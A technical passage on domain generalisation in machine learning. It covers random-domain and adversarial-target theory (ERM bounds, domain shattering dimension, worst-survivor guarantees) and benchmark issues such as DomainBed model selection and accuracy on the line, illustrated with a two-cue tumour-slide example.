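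In the two-cue example, the result depends on what the content encoder keeps. LADDER trains this encoder partly to hide the domain, a form of feature matching, and keeping colour alone hides the domain completely. If the encoder keeps colour, both source classifiers and every weighted average of them predict from colour, so the risk at the third hospital is 0.90. If it keeps only shape, the two classifiers are identical and the risk is 0.25 whatever the weights.

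## Unseen domains as random draws or as an adversary's choice

Methods that look for invariance treat the differences between source domains as a sample of the differences they will encounter in unseen domains. Two hospitals are a very small sample, and they are informative about a third only if it comes from a similar population. Some learning theorists assume that the source and target domains are random draws from one population, so that standard sampling statistics apply to domains as well as to examples. Others let an adversary choose the target, and require only that the learned predictor do about as well as the source data can justify.

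### Drawing the domains at random

The model that Blanchard and his co-authors introduced for blood samples has two rounds of sampling. One draws $n$ domains from a meta-distribution $\mu$, and then $m$ examples from each of them. The target is one more draw from $\mu$. The usual goal is a low average risk over domains:

$$\bar R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\big[R_P(f)\big]$$

The learner has $mn$ examples but only $n$ draws from $\mu$. Suppose that shape matches the label 75% of the time at every hospital, but that colour's match rate varies randomly across hospitals with standard deviation $\sigma$. More slides from the first two hospitals would give more precise estimates of their own rates, 90% and 80%, but not of the average rate over all hospitals. Even with unlimited slides from each hospital, an estimate of that average from $n$ hospitals has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If the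 rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, that error is 20 percentage points with two hospitals and 3 points with 100.

How well colour works depends heavily on $\mu$. The table compares a narrow meta-distribution, in which colour's match rate is uniform between 75% and 95%, with a wide one, in which it is uniform between 0% and 100%. Both ranges include the two rates the developers have seen.

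| Criterion | Follow colour, narrow | Follow colour, wide | Follow shape, either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Risk that 90% of hospitals stay within | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Worst-case risk | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Share of hospitals with risk above 0.25 | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Share of hospitals with risk above 0.20 | 25% | 80% | 100% |

Under the narrow meta-distribution, colour is at least as good as shape by every criterion. Under the wide one, shape is better by every criterion except the last, because colour meets the threshold of 0.20 at one hospital in five and shape never meets it.

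The source data do give some evidence about $\mu$. The narrow distribution is five times as dense as the wide one over the range it covers, so the two observed rates are 25 times as probable under it. But the data can't rule out rare exceptions. Suppose nine hospitals in ten have a match rate between 75% and 95%, and the tenth has one between 5% and 25% because it stains its slides the other way round. Two hospitals chosen at random have an 81% chance of both coming from the majority, so the developers would usually see no sign of the exception.

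In that mixed population, "follow colour" has an average risk of 0.22, still lower than the 0.25 for "follow shape", so a developer who minimises average risk would choose colour, although it is wrong on about 85% of slides at one hospital in ten. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) make the same objection to averages in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*. An average error of 0.25 could mean that a predictor is always right on three quarters of the domains and always wrong on the rest.

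Using a quantile of the domain risks gives the developer some control over this. Eastwood and others proposed in 2022 that, instead of the average risk, one minimise the level that a predictor's risk stays within on, say, 95% of domains. In the mixed population, that level is 0.85 for colour and 0.25 for shape, so the developer would choose shape. At 90% the two rules tie, because the exceptional hospitals then fall just outside the quantile. The percentage therefore determines how rare a kind of hospital must be to have no effect on the criterion.

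One can also fix an acceptable risk $\tau$ and limit the share $\gamma$ of domains that exceed it:

$$\Pr_{P\sim\mu}\big[R_P(f)>\tau\big]\le\gamma$$

This holds exactly when the quantile at level $1-\gamma$ is at most $\tau$. Minimising a quantile means fixing $\gamma$ and looking for the lowest $\tau$, whereas a hospital network with a safety standard might fix $\tau$ and ask how many of its members would fail to meet the standard.

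### What ERM achieves on average

The average risk over domains equals the risk on one distribution that mixes the domains in proportion to their probability. Pooling the source data and applying ERM is therefore a natural way to minimise the average risk. The main difficulty is that the pool may contain few domains.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, make this precise. They assume that the domains are independent draws from an arbitrary meta-distribution, that each source domain supplies the same number of examples, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than the prediction does. Both the inputs and the relation between inputs and labels may vary between domains. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every predictor in the class then satisfies

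$$\bar R(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\mathcal{R}_{mn}+2\mathcal{R}_n+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat R(f)$ is the average loss on the training data, and $\mathcal{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity of the class. This complexity measures how strongly the losses of some predictor in the class can correlate with random coin tosses on $N$ examples. A flexible class has high complexity because it can match almost any pattern of tosses.

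A standard bound for a single domain has one complexity term and one sampling term. The two terms with $n$ alone account for the move to new domains, and extra examples per domain don't reduce them. At 90% confidence, the last term is 2.9 for two hospitals, which makes the bound useless because no risk exceeds 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 1,660 hospitals. The constants in such bounds are usually pessimistic, but the dependence on $n$ is real, as the standard error above shows.

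Li and his co-authors then bound how far ERM falls short of the best predictor in the class. For typical classes the gap is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

so ERM approaches the lowest possible average risk as the number of domains grows. The two-cue example behaves this way. Under the wide meta-distribution, ERM chooses colour whenever colour's average match rate in the sources is above 75%. This happens for one pair of random hospitals in eight, but for only about one set of ten hospitals in 400. With enough hospitals, developers who care about the average don't need to penalise anything or search for invariance.

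Li and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who claims a method is better than ERM should prove either that it converges faster, at least by a constant factor, or that its predictors can extrapolate to new domains without more data. The second kind of proof would probably need assumptions about how the data arise, such as a causal model, and would apply only where those assumptions hold. Their own result is an upper bound on ERM's error, so it doesn't rule out a better general-purpose method. A later version of the work apparently goes further, since Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) cite it in *Rural Readiness* among results that identify formal settings where such methods cannot fundamentally improve on ERM.

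Model complexity enters the bound twice, so the best model for new domains should be simpler or more strongly regularised than the best model for new examples from old domains. To choose the strength of regularisation, Li and colleagues recommend holding out whole domains, which gives an unbiased estimate of the average risk on unseen ones. Held-out examples from the source domains give an estimate that is too optimistic. Even an unbiased estimate can be imprecise, however. Holding out each of the two source hospitals in turn gives "follow colour" an estimated risk of 0.15. This procedure would be right on average over many random pairs of hospitals, but its estimate from this pair is far too low if the wide meta-distribution is the true one.

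An average can also yield a guarantee for most individual domains. Li and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, by which the risk on a random domain satisfies, with probability at least $1-\kappa$,

$$R_P(f)\le\bar R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{Var}_{Q\sim\mu}\big[R_Q(f)\big]}$$

The limit on risk for 90% of domains is the average risk plus three standard deviations. For "follow colour", this limit is 0.32 under the narrow meta-distribution, where the true figure is 0.23, and more than 1 under the wide one. "Follow shape" has the same risk in every domain, so its limit is its average, 0.25. Invariant predictors thus have an advantage that average risk alone doesn't measure.

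Since the variance across all domains is unknown, Li and colleagues replace it with an upper limit that depends only on the average risk. The resulting bound rises and falls with the average risk, so they conclude that a strategy that works well on average should also work in the worst case. This holds for the two bounds, but the strategy with the lower average risk can still have the higher worst-case risk. If colour's match rate is uniform between 70% and 95%, "follow colour" has the lower average risk, 0.175 compared with 0.25, but the higher worst-case risk, 0.30 compared with 0.25.

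More recent work adds assumptions about how the domains are arranged. In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) object that theories of this kind treat a domain as a point without structure, although it is a probability distribution. They measure distances between domains with a Wasserstein distance. Their error bound has an extra term that depends on the curvature of the feature space and on how close the domains' feature distributions are to a common reference. They assume covariate shift, and they require every domain to have a well-behaved density relative to the reference, which rules out a domain whose features never occur in the reference. Covariate shift does not hold for the third hospital, or for any other hospital with a new relation between colour and label.

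### Accuracy on all but a few domains

Dwork, Hu and Shao ask how many domains a learner must train on for its predictor to have an error of at most $\tau$ on all but a fraction $\gamma$ of the domains in the population. They count domains separately from examples because recruiting a hundred more hospitals, for example, is much harder than collecting a hundred more slides.

The main assumption is that some predictor in the class has an error of at most $\tau-\alpha$ on essentially every domain. The domains need not be related in any other way. In the two-cue example, "follow shape" is such a predictor for any $\tau$ of at least $0.25+\alpha$.

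The learner estimates every predictor's error on every source domain and returns the predictor with the lowest worst-domain error. This is group DRO with each source domain as a group. Pooled ERM can fail at this task. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, one predictor has an error of 0.3 on every domain, and another has an error of 0 on half the domains and 0.5 on the other half. ERM selects the second because its average error is only 0.25, but its error exceeds the threshold $\tau=0.3$ on half the domains.

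If a single predictor's error exceeds $\tau$ on more than 10% of hospitals, the chance that it passes at all $n$ randomly drawn hospitals is less than $0.9^n$. This bound is 81% for two hospitals and falls below 5% only at 29. When there are many predictors to choose from, the chance that at least one bad predictor passes everywhere by luck is higher, so the learner needs more hospitals to rule them all out.

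The answer depends on how freely predictors can succeed on some domains and fail on others. A set $S$ of domains is shattered, at threshold $\tau$ and margin $\alpha$, if for every subset $E$ of $S$ the class contains a predictor $f_E$ with

$$R_P(f_E)<\tau-\alpha\ \text{ for } P\in E,\qquad R_P(f_E)>\tau\ \text{ for } P\in S\setminus E$$

The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest set of domains that the class can shatter. It resembles the VC dimension, with whole domains in place of single inputs and success or failure in place of the two labels.

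Two hospitals are enough for an example. Let $\tau=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.1$, so that success means an error below 0.2 and failure an error above 0.3. At hospital A, colour is right on 96% of slides and shape on 68%. At hospital B the figures are the other way round. The cues are independent given the label, as before. Four of the sixteen rules that use the two cues have these errors:

| Rule | Hospital A | Hospital B | Succeeds at |
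|---|---|---|---|
| Report a tumour only if both cues indicate one | 0.18 | 0.18 | Both |
| Follow colour | 0.04 | 0.32 | A only |
| Follow shape | 0.32 | 0.04 | B only |
| Predict the opposite of colour | 0.96 | 0.68 | Neither |

The rules produce every combination of success and failure at the two hospitals, so they shatter this pair. A rule's success at hospital A therefore doesn't determine whether it succeeds at B. A class containing only "follow colour" and "follow shape" couldn't shatter any pair of hospitals, because that requires at least four rules, one for each combination of success and failure.

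Let $G$ be the domain shattering dimension. Provided that the error estimates are accurate enough, Dwork and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share of unseen domains on which the learned predictor exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

$$\frac{G\,(\ln n)^2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

Doubling the number of hospitals therefore roughly halves the share of failures. The gap between ERM and the best average risk shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt n$. The faster rate is possible because some predictor is assumed to succeed everywhere, so one clear failure is enough to reject a candidate. There is also a nearly matching lower bound, but it applies to a slightly stricter threshold and sometimes to a slightly larger family of domains.

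The dimension $G$ is never much larger than the ordinary VC dimension $d$ of the class. Dwork and colleagues prove that

$$G=O\big(d\,\ln(1/\alpha)\big)$$

for any family of domains whatever. The proof turns a shattered set of domains into a set of inputs that the class labels in many different ways:

1. If the class shatters $k$ domains, it contains $2^k$ predictors, one for each subset. Any two of them differ by more than $\alpha$ in their error on at least one of the domains.
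2. On each domain, some sample of order $k/\alpha^2$ examples estimates the errors of all $2^k$ predictors to within $\alpha/2$. Any two predictors therefore have different error rates on at least one of these samples, so they must give different labels to at least one input.
3. Together the samples contain $N$ inputs, where $N$ is of order $k^2/\alpha^2$, and the $2^k$ predictors label them in $2^k$ different ways. By a classical result, the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, a class with VC dimension $d$ can label $N$ inputs in at most about $(eN/d)^d$ ways.
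4. Hence $2^k$ is at most about $(eN/d)^d$. Taking logarithms gives a $k$ of order $d\ln(1/\alpha)$.

Therefore, if the universal predictor exists, any class that is learnable on one domain from finitely many examples is learnable across domains from finitely many domains. The margin enters only through its logarithm, so a margin of 0.01 needs about twice as many domains as one of 0.1. Dwork and colleagues construct classes and domains for which $G$ is this large.

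$G$ can also be far smaller than $d$. Suppose every domain is close to one of $N$ reference domains, meaning that any predictor with an acceptable error on either domain has errors on the two that differ by at most $\alpha/2$. Then $G$ is at most $N$. If a population of hospitals falls into three such types, $G$ is at most three, even for a large neural network. But the developers would need another way to know that $G$ is this small, because $G$, like the VC dimension, is generally hard to compute.

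This theory is of little use to the developers of the tumour model, who have only two source hospitals. The learner returns "follow colour" because its errors there are 0.10 and 0.20. If the wide meta-distribution is correct and $\tau$ is 0.3, colour fails at 70% of hospitals, and the developers' two are among the 30% where it does not. Two hospitals drawn at random would both be in that 30% with probability 9%. With ten, the probability that all of them are is less than six in a million, so the learner would almost certainly return "follow shape".

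### Letting an adversary choose the target

Well-funded research hospitals supply most medical data, and the people who live far from them may differ in diet, environment and genes. Target clinics are therefore not random draws. *Rural Readiness* asks what a learner can still guarantee at a rural clinic when nothing is known about how the clinic relates to the source hospitals.

No absolute promise is possible without a restriction on the target, so Dwork and colleagues compare the learned predictor with others that the same evidence supports. They fix a threshold $\beta$ and let each source domain eliminate every predictor in the class $\mathcal{F}$ whose error on that domain is above $\beta$. The survivors are

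$$\mathcal{F}_\beta=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ R_{P_i}(f)\le\beta\ \text{ for every source domain } P_1,\dots,P_k\}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned predictor $\hat f$ must satisfy

$$R_Q(\hat f)\le\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_\beta}R_Q(f)+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every target } Q$$

The guarantee thus compares the learned predictor with the worst survivor, whereas regret compares it with the best predictor available on the target. It uses the worst survivor because the sources provide no grounds for preferring one survivor to another. If the sources are informative, every survivor does well on the target and the guarantee is strong. Otherwise some survivor does badly, and the learned predictor can do just as badly without violating the guarantee. The guarantee assumes only that some predictor in the class has an error of at most $\alpha$ on every source, with $\alpha$ below $\beta$.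 Dwork and colleagues call such a predictor universal, but it need not do well on the target.

In the two-cue example, let the class contain only "follow colour" and "follow shape", and set $\beta=0.25$. "Follow colour" has errors of 0.10 and 0.20 at the source hospitals, and "follow shape" has an error of 0.25 at both, so both survive. At the third hospital, "follow colour" has an error of 0.90, so the guarantee allows an error that high. "Follow colour" is also the predictor that satisfies the assumption with $\alpha=0.20$.

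Changing the threshold wouldn't help. At 0.20 only colour survives, and no threshold eliminates colour but keeps shape, because colour is more accurate at both sources. Adding the other fourteen rules doesn't change the limit either. One learning procedure in *Rural Readiness* returns any predictor whose measured error on every source is at most the midpoint of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which is 0.225 here. With enough slides, the procedure therefore rejects shape and returns colour, as the definition allows. The guarantee is more useful at a hospital where colour matches the label 85% of the time, because both survivors do reasonably well there and the learned predictor's error can't be much above 0.25.

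### The price in labelled examples

Any survivor meets the guarantee, so the learner only has to find one. With too few examples, it might mistake an eliminated predictor for a survivor. Apart from logarithmic factors, Dwork and colleagues find that the number of source examples required in the worst case is

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\;k\,\big(d+\ln(1/\delta)\big)$$

The first factor reflects how hard it is to distinguish an error of $\alpha$ from one of $\beta$, and is 100 for $\alpha=0.20$ and $\beta=0.25$. The product $k\times d$ matters more. In multi-distribution learning, where the predictor only has to do well on the $k$ source domains, the number of examples needed grows only with the sum $k+d$.

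The proof of the lower bound constructs a class in which one rule has an error of $\alpha$ at every source hospital. For each hospital, the class also contains $M$ decoys, whose error is slightly above $\beta$ at that hospital and $\alpha$ at every other source hospital. Only the first rule therefore has an error of at most $\beta$ at every source hospital. To separate it from a given hospital's decoys, the learner needs examples from that hospital, because the decoys have the same error as the first rule at the others. This takes on the order of $\ln M$ examples per hospital, times the first factor in the formula. Because $M$ can be exponentially large in $d$, the number of examples needed is proportional to $d$ per hospital and to $k\times d$ in total.

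At the target, the surviving rule is always right and each decoy is wrong half the time, so the learner has to identify the survivor. Doing well on the sources is much easier, because the rules err independently within each source hospital and a majority vote of all of them would be almost perfect. At the target, that vote would be little better than a coin toss. Dwork and colleagues show that the learner again needs only as much data as in multi-distribution learning if the class contains all majority votes of its own members and $\beta$ is more than twice $\alpha$. The vote would then itself be a survivor, and the learner would no longer have to do better than the vote to meet the guarantee.

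The cost falls sharply if a predictor may fail at a small share $\gamma$ of the sources and still survive. The factor $k$ then becomes $1/\gamma$:

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\big(d+\ln(1/\delta)\big)$$

For 1,000 hospitals and $\gamma=0.1$, this is a hundredfold reduction in the number of examples needed, and for any fixed $\gamma$ that number is of order $d$ however many hospitals there are. The learner needs fewer examples because it no longer has to check every hospital. It can repeatedly pick a hospital at random, draw a small batch of examples, and record which predictors make too many mistakes on it. A predictor that should be eliminated now fails at more than a share $\gamma$ of the hospitals, so random checks soon detect it.

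Allowing predictors to fail at some sources weakens the guarantee, since more predictors survive and the worst of them may be worse. Suppose the developers have 100 source hospitals. At 99 of them colour matches the label 80–90% of the time, and at the last it matches 10% of the time. Under the strict rule, with $\beta=0.25$, the last hospital eliminates colour, only shape survives, and the guaranteed error at any hospital where shape is right 75% of the time is 0.25 plus $\varepsilon$. If predictors may fail at 1% of the sources, colour survives again and the permitted error at a hospital like the last one returns to 0.90. Dwork and colleagues suggest the relaxed version for cases where some sources may be anomalous, but in this example the anomalous hospital provides the only evidence that colour can fail.

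One might expect a few labelled examples from the target to make up for a shortage of source data. In the worst case they don't. The number of source examples required stays the same, up to a constant factor, until the number of labelled target examples reaches the order of

$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

That many examples would be enough to learn from the target alone. For $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the number is on the order of 100,000. If some survivor is guaranteed to be perfect on the target, $\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon^2$ and the number falls to about 10,000.

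This describes the hardest classes of a given VC dimension, and real problems may be much easier. If the only candidate rules are "follow colour" and "follow shape", then more than 99.9% of the time, ten labelled slides from the third hospital would show that shape is the better rule. Ten slides are enough to learn from the target alone because there are only two rules and the difference between them is so large.

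The survivors also have a guarantee if the sources are random draws from a meta-distribution. Dwork and colleagues prove that, when the number of source domains is large compared with the domain shattering dimension, every predictor that fails on at most a share $\gamma$ of the sources also fails on not much more than a share $\gamma$ of new domains, where failing on a new domain means having an error slightly above $\beta$. The minimax method in the 2025 paper needs accurate error estimates on every source, so it requires on the order of $k\times d$ labelled examples in total. The relaxed method requires only about $d/\gamma$. To keep failures to roughly 1% of new hospitals, developers would still need to recruit at least hundreds of hospitals, but the number of slides they must label would no longer grow with the number of hospitals.

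## What the benchmarks measure

The bounds in the last section involve dozens or hundreds of domains, but the image benchmarks researchers usually use to compare methods have between three and six. Researchers train on all but one domain, measure accuracy on the one held out, and repeat this until every domain has been the target. A method's score is its average accuracy over the targets. In practice, the domains are the ones people were able to collect. If they were instead random draws from a meta-distribution, the score would estimate the method's average accuracy on a new domain, though from only a handful of draws.

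### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods, tested on different data sets with different networks and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight alternatives under identical conditions, in a test suite called DomainBed. Four of the alternatives (DANN, a class-conditional version of DANN, CORAL and MMD) match features across domains. The other four were IRM; group DRO, with domains as groups; Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains; and MLDG, which uses meta-learning to train for generalisation across domains.

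Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used seven data sets. Two consist of handwritten digits: Colored MNIST and a version in which the digits are rotated by a different angle in each domain. PACS has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Terra Incognita has photographs of animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations. The others are VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet. For each method and target, they tried 20 random settings, and they repeated the entire study three times with new random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks.

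Their version of ERM beat the best published results they found on four of the data sets. On PACS it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5%, and its lead on the other three was between 0.8 and 2.0 percentage points. The comparison wasn't like for like, because they used a larger network than most earlier work (ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18), altered the training images more heavily and tuned more carefully. They say the result does not refute the earlier papers, since other methods might gain as much from the same improvements. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) goes further and describes the finding as proof that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

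The comparison under equal conditions is better evidence for that view. No method's average over the seven data sets was more than one point above ERM's. The error bars are small, about half a point for ERM on PACS. They reflect randomness in training, hyperparameter search and data splits, but not in the choice of domains, so the methods might rank differently on four other styles of picture.

The average also hides how uneven the scores are. On PACS, ERM was 97.8% accurate when photographs were the target and 79.1% when sketches were. The networks had been pretrained on a large collection of photographs, so photographs were hardly an unseen domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that the usual definition of the task doesn't address pretrained weights, and that information about the test domain can leak into the comparison. *Failure Modes of Domain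 Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) argues that a single accuracy figure doesn't show why a method fails, and proposes splitting the error into components with different causes.

### Choosing a model without the target

Researchers have to choose settings for every method, such as the weight on IRM's penalty. In ordinary supervised learning they pick the settings that do best on held-out data from the distribution of interest, but in domain generalisation no such data are available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Any such rule relies on an assumption about the target distribution, and they compared three rules.

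In training-domain validation, developers set aside a fifth of the images from each source domain, pool them, and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on the pool. This is reasonable if the target resembles the sources. In leave-one-domain-out validation, they hold out each source domain in turn, average the accuracies on the held-out domains, and retrain on all the sources with the best settings. This assumes that source and target domains are drawn from one meta-distribution and that the goal is high average accuracy. In test-domain validation, they choose the settings that do best on labelled images from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this the oracle and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark a method. They include it to show how much accuracy a better selection rule might add, and allow only 20 evaluations on the target, one for each combination of settings.

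In the two-cue example, a developer using either of the source-only selection rules would choose colour. With labelled slides from the third hospital, the developer would choose shape, or "predict the opposite of colour" if that were a candidate, because it scores 90% there. Selecting a model on target data can therefore favour one that would fail at the next hospital.

The choice of rule mattered more in DomainBed than the choice of method:

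| How the settings were chosen | ERM, average | Best other method, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM is clearly better than ERM on Colored MNIST only when someone uses target labels to choose the settings, which agrees with Kamath and colleagues' criticism of the original experiment. Colored MNIST also accounts for both of MMD's leads in the table. Without it, ERM would lead MMD by 0.3 points under either rule.

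The two-cue example explains the figure of 52.0% almost exactly, because Colored MNIST has the same three domains. When the reversed domain is the target, ERM relies on colour and its accuracy is 10%. When either of the others is the target, the reversed domain is among the sources, so colour matches the label on only 45% or 50% of the pooled images. ERM then relies on shape, and its accuracy is 75%. The average over the three targets is 53.3%.

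The low scores under leave-one-domain-out validation probably have a similar explanation. When the reversed domain is one of the two sources, each trial trains on one source and tests on the other, where colour means the opposite. A network that has learned to use colour is right 10% or 20% of the time, and one that has learned nothing is right 50% of the time, so the rule favours settings under which the network hardly learns. A network that guessed on two targets and followed colour on the third would average 37%, close to what most of the methods scored.

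Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also questioned the data sets. They asked why anyone should expect a network trained on realistic images to classify cartoons, when labelling a few cartoons would be easier. They noted that in every data set except Colored MNIST, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to the labels. In Ye and colleagues' terms, only Colored MNIST tests correlation shift, while the other six data sets mainly test diversity shift.

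### WILDS and accuracy on the line

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) assembles ten data sets whose shifts come from real applications, including Camelyon17, CivilComments, the FMoW satellite images and the iWildCam wildlife photographs. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, methods that do well on artificial tasks still lose a lot of accuracy on these shifts. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang et al., 2025) cites WILDS and DomainBed as evidence that no method consistently outperforms ERM.

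In DomainBed, techniques that improve accuracy on the sources, such as larger networks and careful tuning, also seemed to improve it on the targets. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this pattern is widespread. Across many models, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, close to a straight line. This held for variants of the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for an artificial task of estimating the pose of objects, and for FMoW and iWildCam. It also held across network architectures, settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for Camelyon17.

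Researchers plot the accuracies on a probit scale, which applies the inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ of the normal distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so differences near 100% aren't squeezed together. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues define the pattern by the condition that, for some slope $a$ and small $\epsilon$, every model $f$ satisfies

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f))\big|\le\epsilon$$

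The Pearson correlation measures how closely the models lie along a line. It is 1 for points on a rising line, −1 for points on a falling line, and near 0 when there is no linear relation.

Accuracy can fall under the shift even when the line is perfect. With $a=2$ and $\epsilon=0$, a model with an ID accuracy of 97.7% has an OOD accuracy of 84.1%, and one with 84.1% has 69.1%. The first loses about 14 points and the second 15, but the order of the models stays the same. A perfect line would therefore justify choosing models by training-domain validation, since the best model on the sources would also be the best on the target.

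Some researchers concluded from this pattern that harmful spurious features must be rare in practice. A model that relies on such a feature should gain accuracy on the sources and lose it on the target, which would seldom happen if models with higher ID accuracy nearly always have higher OOD accuracy. The tabular data that Liu and colleagues studied are evidence against this conclusion, since source accuracy predicted target accuracy poorly where concept shift dominated. For images, the conclusion depends on whether the benchmarks contain shifts that would reveal the harm.

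### Benchmarks without harmful shifts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks are misspecified, meaning that a model that exploits every correlation in the training data still does well on the test data. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a related workshop paper by three of the same researchers, describes one such condition. The correlations between labels and non-causal features must either reverse on the test data or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

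The two-cue example shows how weak is weak enough. Consider models that follow colour on a randomly chosen fraction $c$ of images and shape on the rest. On the pooled sources, where colour matches the label 85% of the time, their accuracy is $0.75+0.10c$, so the models that use colour most are the most accurate. On a target where colour matches the label with probability $p$, it is

$$0.75+(p-0.75)\,c$$

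If $p$ is above 0.75, the models that use colour most are also the most accurate on the target. Even if colour's reliability fell from 85% to 76%, ID and OOD accuracy would still rise together. The relation turns negative only when colour predicts the label less well than shape does. Between $p=0.5$ and $p=0.75$, colour's correlation with the label keeps its direction but is too weak to be worth using, and below 0.5 it reverses. On a benchmark whose targets all have $p$ above 0.75, a method that successfully stopped models from using colour would score below ERM.

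Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. Researchers trained a model to recognise a collapsed lung on X-rays, but many of the X-rays that showed one also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A second hospital's archive would probably contain the same tubes, so a model that relied on them would do well there. It would fail on new, untreated patients, who are the ones a hospital would want the model for.

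Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined data sets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most show accuracy on the line, which suggests that they are misspecified for this purpose. They recommend choosing benchmarks without it and looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations. They also advise against averaging over data sets. In Colored MNIST, for example, only one of the three targets penalises the use of colour. ERM scores 10% on that target, but the other two raise its average to over 50%.

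Small changes to the source domains can also remove the difficulty. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When colour matched the label 70% of the time in the new domain, the standard methods still did far worse on the reversed domain than on the others. When it matched only 20% of the time, their worst accuracy came much closer to their median. The two-cue example gives the same result. With the 20% domain added, colour matches the label on at most 63% of the pooled images, whichever domain is held out, so ERM always follows shape.

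One reason for caution about the argument from misspecification is that the line also depends on which models the researchers compare. Suppose every model follows colour on 20% of images and shape on the rest, and the models differ only in how often they misread a cue. A model that never misreads one has an accuracy of 77% on the sources and 62% at the third hospital. A model that misreads the cue in one image in five has accuracies of 66% and 57%. The two accuracies rise together although colour has reversed completely, because models that misread fewer cues also read shape more accurately. To use the line as a test of a benchmark, researchers therefore need models that differ in the cues they rely on.

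A benchmark can be useless for testing robustness to spurious features and still be representative of the target domains people meet in practice. If the data sets in WILDS are typical of real applications, then spurious correlations may rarely reverse across a whole domain in a harmful way. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues show that the benchmarks can't be used to determine how well methods cope with a reversal. How often reversals happen is a separate empirical question, and data sets chosen because they contain reversals wouldn't answer it either.

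### Searching for subsets where the relation reverses

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for harm inside the existing test sets. A test set mixes many kinds of image, and a rising line over the whole set could conceal a falling one over part of it. Their method, OODSelect, searches for such a part:

1. Train a large and varied collection of models on the source domains, and record each model's ID accuracy and which OOD test images it classifies correctly.
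2. Fix a subset size $S$, and give each test image $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\,\mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ is a model's accuracy on the weighted images, and the penalty keeps the total weight close to $S$. The weights tend towards 0 or 1, so they define a subset. Trying every subset would be impossible, and gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

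They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each data set. They used language models for the comments, and models ranging from older convolutional networks to vision transformers for the other data sets. They used 60% of the models to find the subset, 20% to tune the search, and the remaining 20% to compute the final correlations. They count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table gives the largest subset with a reversal for each test set. The rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

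| Test set | Correlation, full set | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
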